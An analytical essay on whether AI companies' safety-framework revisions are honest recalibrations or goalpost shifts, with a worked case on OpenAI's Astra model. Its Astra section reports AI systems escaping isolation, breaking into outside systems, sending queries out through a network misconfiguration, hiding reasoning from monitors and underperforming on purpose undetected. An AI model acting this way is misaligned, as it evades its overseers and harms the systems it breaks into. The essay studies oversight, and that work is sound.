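Their most troubling example is in a footnote that cites AI Lab Watch. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. The timing looks very bad. In xAI's defence, companies publish drafts partly so that they can change them, but xAI would still need to explain why it removed these thresholds.

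### Was Anthropic's 2024 revision a step backwards?

The most useful disagreement between SaferAI and Stein-Perlman was about version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI argued that this version was weaker and vaguer than the original. He wrote that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with descriptions of what it hoped to detect and achieve, and was in effect asking the public to trust it with the details.

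In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic a lower score than in October 2024. The drop doesn't measure the effect of the revision, because SaferAI had changed its method in between. It used to grade everything a company published, including research papers and system cards, and now grades only the framework.

When another user posted Papadatos's criticism below Stein-Perlman's article, Stein-Perlman replied point by point. He agreed that the threshold for AI research was much higher than before and that the ASL-3 rules for released models were weaker, though not hugely. But he thought the threshold for weapons had barely moved and the security standard was no weaker. He accepted that the new policy was vaguer, but said the old one had never been as precise as Papadatos suggested.

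The clearest number in the old policy supports him. Under the 2023 policy, a model reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at more than 50% of certain tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman had accused Anthropic of treating this threshold as a mere early warning when it tested Claude 3 Opus. Another commenter concluded from the documents that the 50% applied to a whole class of tasks, while Anthropic's early warning used five examples. The company had not clearly changed its policy. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation and corrected it wherever he had repeated it.

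A specialist who followed these documents closely had misread the most precise threshold in the policy. The commenter also found that the five tasks were a poor warning, because a model that can do half of all such tasks has a 50% chance of passing two or fewer of any five. Although the threshold gave a number, it didn't specify which tasks counted or how many Anthropic had to try.

Stein-Perlman was at first unhappy with the new security standard too. He thought the policy as a whole failed what he calls the LeCun test. A policy passes if it would keep people safe even at a company whose leaders doubted, like the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that AI poses catastrophic risks. He changed his mind after another commenter replied that, although Anthropic had abandoned some specific measures, it now described more exactly which attackers it had to stop and how it would check its defences. Stein-Perlman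 came to think that settling on particular safeguards in advance would waste effort, because nobody yet knows which will work best.

SaferAI and Stein-Perlman disagree because they want a framework to do different things. SaferAI wants outsiders to be able to predict what a company will do and check whether it did it, which is easiest with numbers and named measures. Stein-Perlman wants the company to end up with good safeguards and is willing to let it argue for them later.

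The insider rule shows that a precise description can sometimes serve the same purpose as a number. Because Anthropic had stated in version 2.0 which insiders its security had to stop, Greenblatt could see in May 2025 that the company had narrowed the group. However, SaferAI has the stronger argument about the policy Anthropic actually adopted. Stein-Perlman accepts that flexible commitments need outside auditors to be strong, but version 2.0 let Anthropic's own executives judge the safeguards.

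### Other judges

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI, publishes the index about twice a year. Its staff collect the evidence, the experts decide how much weight to give each part, and the institute averages their grades.

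The July 2026 edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute recommends that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse these changes.

The reviewers' published comments cover the direction of the changes, but not which models the companies were about to release or whether the reasons for the changes were any good. As a result, the same label covers a promise that Anthropic openly withdrew and an exception that OpenAI may never have used. Stein-Perlman had called OpenAI's exception good, partly because it might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. The institute's reviewers thought the same kind of clause would encourage all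 developers to lower their standards together. Both effects are possible, but Stein-Perlman was less worried, partly because he didn't think the framework was strong enough to constrain OpenAI anyway.

Anthropic still received a B− for its framework, the highest grade of the nine, and its overall grade stayed at C+. The reviewers graded whole frameworks and found Anthropic's the most detailed, so a company can weaken its most important promise and still receive the highest grade.

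METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes features that the policies share, such as conditions for halting development and procedures for updating the policy, without scoring them. It is most useful for finding matching passages in different companies' frameworks. The Midas Project, by contrast, acted more like a prosecutor in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, focusing on one rule and one model.

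### Which of the four tests they apply

The trackers don't use the terms direction, timing, approval and reasons, but their judgements can be sorted under them.

| | Direction | Timing | Approval | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman's two posts | Explicit: he labels changes weaker or better | Not applied | Implicit: he asks who decides, and doubts that anyone at OpenAI could stop its leaders | Explicit: he accepts some of the companies' reasons and rejects others |
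| Stelling and colleagues | Explicit: they list changes that lowered scores | Implicit: they warn about changes close to a release | Implicit: they give credit for boards, committees and audits | Explicit, but only whether the company gave reasons |
| Future of Life Institute | Explicit, for promises to pause | Not applied | Implicit: reviewers ask who can halt a release | Not applied |
| The Midas Project on GPT-5.3-Codex | Implicit: it treats the new reading as a way around the rule | Explicit: it argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release | Not applied | Explicit: it disputed the evidence that the model lacked autonomy |

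The trackers all look at the direction of a change, which only requires comparing the old and new texts. Judging timing takes much more work, and their best contributions on it, such as the note about Grok 4, are asides. Greenblatt made the most thorough public objection to a late change as an individual researcher who happened to notice it.

These evaluators also cover only part of the approval test, because they ask who can stop a dangerous release but rarely who can stop a change to the rules. Stelling and colleagues come closest, since they mention that Anthropic's board approves changes to the company's policy. But they gave Anthropic only 25% for board oversight because it has no board committee dedicated to risk.

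### How far to rely on the trackers

A tracker's grade often describes a framework the company has already replaced. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. AI Lab Watch had closed five months before the first of them, and Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2, from May 2025. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's own index used evidence only up to 3 June, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's July change to its threshold for automated research. Readers should check which version a grade covers before relying on it.

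These delays are partly due to staffing. AI Lab Watch had no funder to please, but it depended on one person's willingness to continue. For SaferAI's paper, six authors read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote more than 100,000 words of explanations and suggestions. Reviews that detailed can't keep up with a company that amends its policy every few weeks.

The trackers also depend on what companies publish. The institute says it must assume official reports are truthful. A company can score badly because its framework is short, even if its staff are careful, and it can score well for detailed promises that it ignores. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

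Several bad verdicts on a framework may also be less independent than they seem, because the trackers share material. The institute takes its criteria for safety frameworks and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and it uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in another area. Its reviewers choose their own grades, but they may miss a change that SaferAI has overlooked.

Some trackers have ties to the companies and disputes they judge. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of 12, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. The score may be fair by their criteria, but a framework is likely to cover what its graders look for if they helped write it. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode,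 whose general counsel publicly rejected OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute also counts whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which have little to do with whether a revision was justified.

SaferAI's method tends to treat loosening as bad, because it scores "we may" below "we will" whatever the company does in practice. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI dropped a commitment to search for kinds of danger nobody had yet thought of. Stelling and colleagues cite the commitment as a good practice since lost. Stein-Perlman was glad that OpenAI dropped it, because he thought that it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

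If he is right, OpenAI would have kept getting credit for a promise it wasn't keeping, and lost it only when its framework became more accurate. Companies that care about their scores might leave promises they no longer keep in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues recognise a related danger, that public grading may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. But excusing deletions because they are honest also has a drawback, because once OpenAI had removed its promise of outside audits, nobody could hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts a similar tradeoff in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that it is better to break a commitment officially now than silently later.

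Criticism from trackers has occasionally changed what a company writes. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests without amending its policy. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that readers could interpret the old text as requiring an amendment. It said the new policy resolved the ambiguity and that it would clarify such points proactively in future. Stein-Perlman later withdrew the harsher part of his complaint.

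Cases where a tracker persuaded a company to restore a rule it had loosened are harder to find. Anthropic did not restore its March 2025 wording on insiders after Greenblatt objected. Its latest policy, version 3.4, still lacks the promise to pause that the institute asked it in July 2026 to restore.

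## Combining the tests: OpenAI's Astra model as a worked case

The four tests often disagree. Suppose ten of the practice networks really are flawed, and an outsider is judging Alder's June revision. The revision loosens the framework, it came after the model had scored 24, and only Alder's own managers approved it. But the published reason is true, and anyone who inspects the ten networks can confirm it. Three of the four tests count against Alder, but a majority vote is a poor way to decide, because some of these signs are almost as common in honest revisions as in dishonest ones.

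### How much each sign is worth

A sign's likelihood ratio measures how strongly it points to a goalpost shift rather than a recalibration. It is the share of goalpost shifts that show the sign divided by the share of recalibrations that show it. If 80% of goalpost shifts and 40% of recalibrations come late, lateness has a ratio of 2. A sign with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 counts in the developer's favour.

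The reader also needs prior odds, which are the odds of goalpost shifting before looking at this particular revision. The formula is then a multiplication:

odds of goalpost shifting = prior odds × direction ratio × timing ratio × approval ratio × reasons ratio

If 20 of every 100 revisions are goalpost shifts and the other 80 are recalibrations, the prior odds of a goalpost shift are 20 to 80, or 0.25. These figures and those in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often each sign occurs.

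| What the outsider sees | Share of goalpost shifts | Share of recalibrations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The revision loosens the framework | 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| It came after the results | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Nobody independent could refuse it | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| The reasons hold up when checked | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |

Multiplying gives odds of 0.25 × 2.5 × 2 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.75. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%.

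### Signs that come together

That figure is too high. Multiplying the first two ratios assumes that honest revisions are no more likely to loosen the framework when they come late than when they come early. But honest late revisions often do loosen it, because people sometimes discover that a test is too easy only when a model scores high on it. The next table keeps the same totals but allows lateness and loosening to be correlated.

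| | Late and loosening | Loosening but early | Late but not loosening | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 goalpost shifts | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 recalibrations | 24 | 8 | 8 | 40 |

Now 80% of goalpost shifts are both late and loosening, against 30% of recalibrations, so the ratio for the pair is 2.67 rather than 5. The odds fall to 0.25 × 2.67 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, or a probability of about 29%. A reader should treat signs that tend to occur together as one sign and ask how often the combination is found in each kind of revision.

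The answer depends heavily on the reader's starting estimate. Someone who thinks half of all revisions are goalpost shifts would get odds of 1.6, or 62%, from the same evidence. Two readers who disagree about a revision may therefore differ only in how much they trusted the company beforehand.

Alder did change its pass mark because of the score, so an outsider who settled on 29% would wrongly think it probably hadn't. A company can hide that motive behind a true explanation. The most helpful evidence would be something a company avoiding a consequence would hardly ever do. Suppose Alder held the model that scored 24 to the old mark and delayed the launch until the filter was ready. If 40% of honest revisers would do that but only 5% of goalpost shifters, the ratio is one-eighth, and the odds that Alder moved the goalposts drop from 0.4 to 0.05, which makes the delay stronger evidence than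 any of the four tests.

### Astra, from August to November 2026

OpenAI's Astra is a harder case than Alder because the company announced that it would rewrite its framework in the same month that a model approached the framework's highest threshold. The April 2025 version was in force throughout.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused some work | Nothing new until a model reaches the threshold, then a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
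| 18 August | Announced a rewrite of the framework, with its largest training run still on hold | The same, since an announcement amends nothing |
| 28 August | Restarted that run | For a Critical model, safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development |
| 1 September | Declared the threshold met and the safeguards good enough for release | Sufficient safeguards during development and before release |
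| 3 September | Released the model with restrictions | The same |
| 18 November | Published a new account of how it manages risk | The same, with no replacement in sight |

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

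#### A partial pause

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On a strict reading, the framework did not yet require any action, because OpenAI had not determined that Astra had reached the threshold. The company treated this uncertainty as enough reason to pause any Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls.

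Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed itself to pausing development at Critical. OpenAI's actual pause was narrower, since some Astra training and testing continued. If the halt rule already applied, OpenAI could continue that work only once it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it listed the new controls in general terms, including isolated test environments and encryption of the model's weights. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the preceding weeks. OpenAI did not say when it considered the standard complete, so outsiders can't tell whether some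 of the work went ahead too early.

The two-week pause that made headlines may have had little to do with the threshold. It covered some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI later said the pause took place in the weeks after a security incident in July, so it may have begun before anyone had reached a conclusion about Astra. The hold on the largest run lasted longer and is better evidence that OpenAI was willing to give something up.

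#### The reasons for a rewrite

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that during an internal cybersecurity test in July, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the model mainly responsible was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical.

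The general duty to control risks during development begins at Critical, but a model that was probably below Critical had already done real damage during development. This is a good reason to rewrite the framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters the company was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do. A framework that ties safeguards to a model's measured ability can fail when the measurement is wrong.

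The timing is still uncomfortable. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the document "now that models are approaching or reaching the critical thresholds", which is when a developer has most to gain from a looser rule. But in practice OpenAI tightened its safeguards by making a new monitoring system compulsory for all reinforcement learning, and for all evaluations with tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This includes models the old text would not have covered. The requirement isn't in the framework yet, so OpenAI could drop it without an amendment.

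#### Declaring the threshold met

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model writes attacks that use known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on the new set than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

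OpenAI could have argued that Astra didn't meet the threshold, which refers to "many" well-defended systems, because the expert tests OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system. It had made a similar move in February, when it read a narrower meaning into its rule for GPT-5.3-Codex. That it didn't do so for Astra is the best evidence of good faith in the episode.

However, the declaration caused very little delay. Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after its first warning. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported. A company has less reason to dispute a threshold if crossing it delays a release by only a few weeks. Holden Karnofsky made a similar point in defence of dropping Anthropic's promise to pause.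 But a threshold with such small consequences also does little to restrain the company.

#### Judging the safeguards

The framework required safeguards that "sufficiently" reduce the risk, but OpenAI had not published a measure of what would be sufficient at Critical. In the 25 days from 7 August to 1 September, it worked out the stricter requirements, built much of what was needed to meet them, and judged the result good enough. OpenAI did not change the threshold, but the standard for safeguards had never been fixed, so nobody can say whether OpenAI changed that standard.

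Some of the evidence for the safeguards is strong. When OpenAI disguised harmful hacking requests to get them past Astra's safety training, the model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters behind the model would have to catch the rest, about one in twelve. OpenAI also set very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

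But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. The framework suggests that the case for release should hold up despite such signs. OpenAI replied that the results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reply is fair, but it relies on the alignment tests, and good behaviour in a test is less reassuring from a model that can conceal why it behaved well.

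An incident on 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, tested the training safeguards. An agent working on a training task exploited a misconfiguration in the system that turns web names into addresses and sent questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI, 日本時事新聞 reports. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top-priority, they took about five times as long as they should have.

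OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The episode is evidence against the judgement that the safeguards were sufficient in late August, but it also suggests that the company is willing to stop when they fail.

### What became of the framework

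OpenAI appears not to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, more than three months after announcing the rewrite. In late September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, and said it was still "working on a framework" to codify this. Its news page, *Safety*, lists no such framework among the items from 7 October to 9 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI dated 30 November, proposes safety standards for the whole industry rather than changes to the company's own rules.

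OpenAI has kept the Critical threshold so far. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has separate sections on evaluations for High and Critical abilities.

The next day OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the closest thing yet to a preview of the rewrite. It is organized around three stages of a model's development and use instead of levels of danger. While researchers train and test a model, OpenAI relies mostly on isolating and monitoring it. When staff start using it in their ordinary work, and again when the public does, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on filters. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees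 them.

A stage-based approach protects against a model whose abilities the company has underestimated. But if it ever replaces the thresholds, outsiders lose a fixed point to check against. They can compare a test score with a published threshold, but they can't easily tell whether a review was strict.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and how to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report and argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team" and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its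 head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin added the denial to the article and admitted that the outlet should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether what remains is still a team. This disagreement has limited bearing on the approval test, because OpenAI's leaders make the decisions, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. But both the leaders and the group rely on others to assemble the evidence. A reorganisation just before the first Critical assessment could have weakened that work without any change to the framework's text, though no public evidence shows that it did.

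### A verdict on Astra

On direction, OpenAI has tightened its practice without changing the text. On timing, it announced the rewrite late, 12 days after learning that Astra might be Critical. The case is weak on approval, because OpenAI's own leaders decided to release the model. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research both evaluated it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Since November, four outside organisations, including METR, have also been assessing OpenAI's models and safeguards from within the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They can examine and publish, but they cannot refuse approval. The reasons for a rewrite are specific and rest on new evidence.

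Together, these signs make it unlikely that OpenAI shifted the Critical threshold in 2026. A company trying to avoid the threshold would probably not have announced that its model had crossed it. It is not yet clear whether the rewrite will be a recalibration. That depends mostly on whether the new text still requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards, and whether it keeps both ways of reaching Critical. OpenAI would also improve the rules by stating how much protection is sufficient and by including its new monitoring of less capable models.

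### The main revisions, scored

The verdicts in this table are judgements, and a reader with different prior odds could reasonably change several of them.

| Revision | Direction | Timing | Approval | Reasons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: version 2.0 | Both | Seven months before its first ASL-3 model | Board | Mostly sound, but one deletion went unlisted | Mostly recalibration |
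| Anthropic, March 2025: dropping the promise to define the next level early | Loosens | After it expected to need ASL-3 | Board | Plausible, with no new evidence | Doubtful |
| OpenAI, April 2025: new criteria for which dangers to track | Both | Two months before it announced that its models were nearing High in biology | Leadership, which the board can reverse | Clear, but a danger can drop out for being hard to measure | Mixed |
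| Anthropic, May 2025: narrower insider rule | Loosens | Eight days before the launch | Board | No new evidence | Probably goalpost shifting |
| xAI, August 2025: final framework without the draft's thresholds | Loosens | A month after a model exceeded them | Unknown | No known explanation | Probably goalpost shifting, though the old text was a draft |
| OpenAI, February 2026: new reading of the rule for GPT-5.3-Codex | Loosens | The day of the release | Nobody named | Reasonable in principle, weak for this model | Probably goalpost shifting |
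| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause withdrawn | Loosens | Before it came due, but with that in view | Board | Open and detailed | Goalpost shifting if two years is "soon", but openly argued |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026: version 3.1 | Both | Unclear | An unnamed body | Two loosenings went unlisted | Probably recalibration |
| Anthropic, May 2026: novel weapons threshold | Both | Weeks after one model met a literal reading of the old wording, and weeks before the next came near the new one | Board | A real defect, but the new wording covers less | Mixed |
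| Anthropic, July 2026: automated research threshold | Loosens | No released model known to be affected | Board | Specific, with no new evidence | Probably recalibration |
| OpenAI, August 2026: rewrite announced | No text yet | After the first results | Not yet known | Specific, with new evidence | Too early to judge |

The approval column hardly helps to separate these cases, because no independent outsider is known to have had the power to refuse any of them. In the illustrative figures above, 10% of goalpost shifts and 25% of recalibrations involve an outsider with that power. The absence of one therefore multiplies the odds of goalpost shifting by only 1.2, while the presence of one would multiply them by 0.4. So adding an independent veto would do more to make a developer believable than lacking one does to make it suspect.

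Timing separates the cases better. The three revisions that most resemble moving the goalposts all came within about a month of the release of the model they affected.

### Honest changes that look bad, and evasions that look fine

Suppose a typing error in Alder's framework gives the pass mark as 2 networks, although every earlier draft gave it as 20. Nobody notices until the day before a harmless model's launch, when the model breaks into three networks, and Alder's managers correct the number that evening. The correction comes late, loosens the rule and has no independent approval, but the drafts prove that it is right. A reader who only counted tests would condemn the correction, but reasons this easy to check should outweigh the other three tests together.

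A reader could make the same mistake in less clear cases, such as Anthropic's rewording of its novel weapons threshold after Claude Mythos Preview exposed a defect in it. Companies also do better on the tests, as they do on SaferAI's scores, if they ignore a written promise than if they delete it.

A company can also evade a threshold and still pass all four tests. The simplest way is never to revise anything. Alder could have set its pass mark at 39 of the 40 networks from the start and never needed to change it. Or it could keep the mark at 20 but give the model ten minutes on each network instead of a day, which would lower the score without changing the text. The four tests don't cover whether the original threshold was any good or whether the company evaluates its models properly.

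A vague requirement is useful to a developer in the same way. If a framework calls for "sufficient" safeguards and leaves the details for later, the developer can write them once it knows what it can build, and adding them looks like progress. Astra's safeguards fit this description, whatever OpenAI intended. The remedy is to treat the first definition of a vague requirement as a revision too, and to ask when the developer wrote it and who could have rejected it.

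A model can also make a threshold ineffective by underperforming on purpose without the monitors noticing. Astra did this in tests where OpenAI told it to evade the monitors. The developer may then honestly report a score below the threshold, with no revision to the threshold for anyone to judge.

### Gradual drift

Suppose that every March, with no new model in training, Alder's engineers find two practice networks that really are too easy and raise the pass mark by two. The retired grid engineer sees all the evidence and agrees each time. Each revision passes the tests of timing, approval and reasons, and is too small and well founded to cause much concern. After five years the mark is 30, the same level Alder was criticised for adopting in a single June meeting.

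The mark could drift like this without anyone being dishonest, because the engineers only look for networks that are too easy. If some of the others are harder to break into than a real power company's, nobody finds out, because a model that fails on them causes no inconvenience.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster that killed all seven crew members. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design was not supposed to allow. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers gradually accepted more damage as normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". The people involved mostly followed their own procedures, so a compliance check would have found little wrong. But they compared each flight with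 the last one they had accepted, when they needed to compare it with the original design.

Small steps add up faster in AI because revisions come so quickly. If each revision raised the risk a company accepts by 10%, eight would more than double it (1.1^8 ≈ 2.14). Anthropic amended its policy four times in the 134 days after version 3.0 took effect, and at that pace eight amendments would take about nine months. Many of those amendments loosened nothing, so this example just illustrates the speed, but a reader who compares each version only with the previous one could miss a change that large.

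One defence is to keep a fixed list of imaginary models and check each new version of the framework against it. Alder's list might include a model that breaks into 25 networks unaided, and one that breaks into 15 but can also write convincing emails to a power company's staff. Alder would record which of these models needs the filter under each version. Any model that needed the filter under the first version but no longer does would reveal the drift, even if each change was reasonable. Outsiders could keep such a list just as easily, and they would have less reason to leave out awkward cases.

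Reporting incidents also works against drift, because it makes people explain a failure before they get used to it. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This helps only if disclosures lead to changes, because a company could publish a steady series of escapes and let its readers get used to them.

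### Should every loosening cost a company something?

Alder might not know, when writing its first framework, whether the right pass mark is 20 or 30. If it publishes 20 and later has to loosen the rule to 30, critics will accuse it of moving the goalposts. Tightening the rule from 30 to 20 would earn it some praise, so a company that cared only about its reputation would publish 30. But if the right mark were 20, the gang in Alder's example could use an unfiltered model until somebody noticed the mistake.

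Critics who condemn every loosening of a threshold therefore push companies to set lax or vague ones from the start. Karnofsky has had second thoughts about how ambitious Anthropic's first policy was, which suggests that this pressure is real.

Never objecting when a company loosens a rule is no better, because a strict threshold is useful to outsiders only if the company faces serious consequences for abandoning it. Without them, Alder can publish a mark of 10, take credit for being strict, and raise the mark each time a model reaches it.

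It makes more sense for the penalty to depend on how the company made the change. Alder could state in its first framework that 20 is provisional, and that it will raise the threshold if people with no hacking experience can break into any of the practice networks. If that happens, even in the month before a launch, Alder has followed a rule that its readers could see in advance, and they have little to complain about. If Alder raises the threshold for some other reason, readers should be as hard on it as before. The condition has to be narrow enough that it might never be met. A promise to revise the threshold "as we learn more" is too broad, because a company always learns more.
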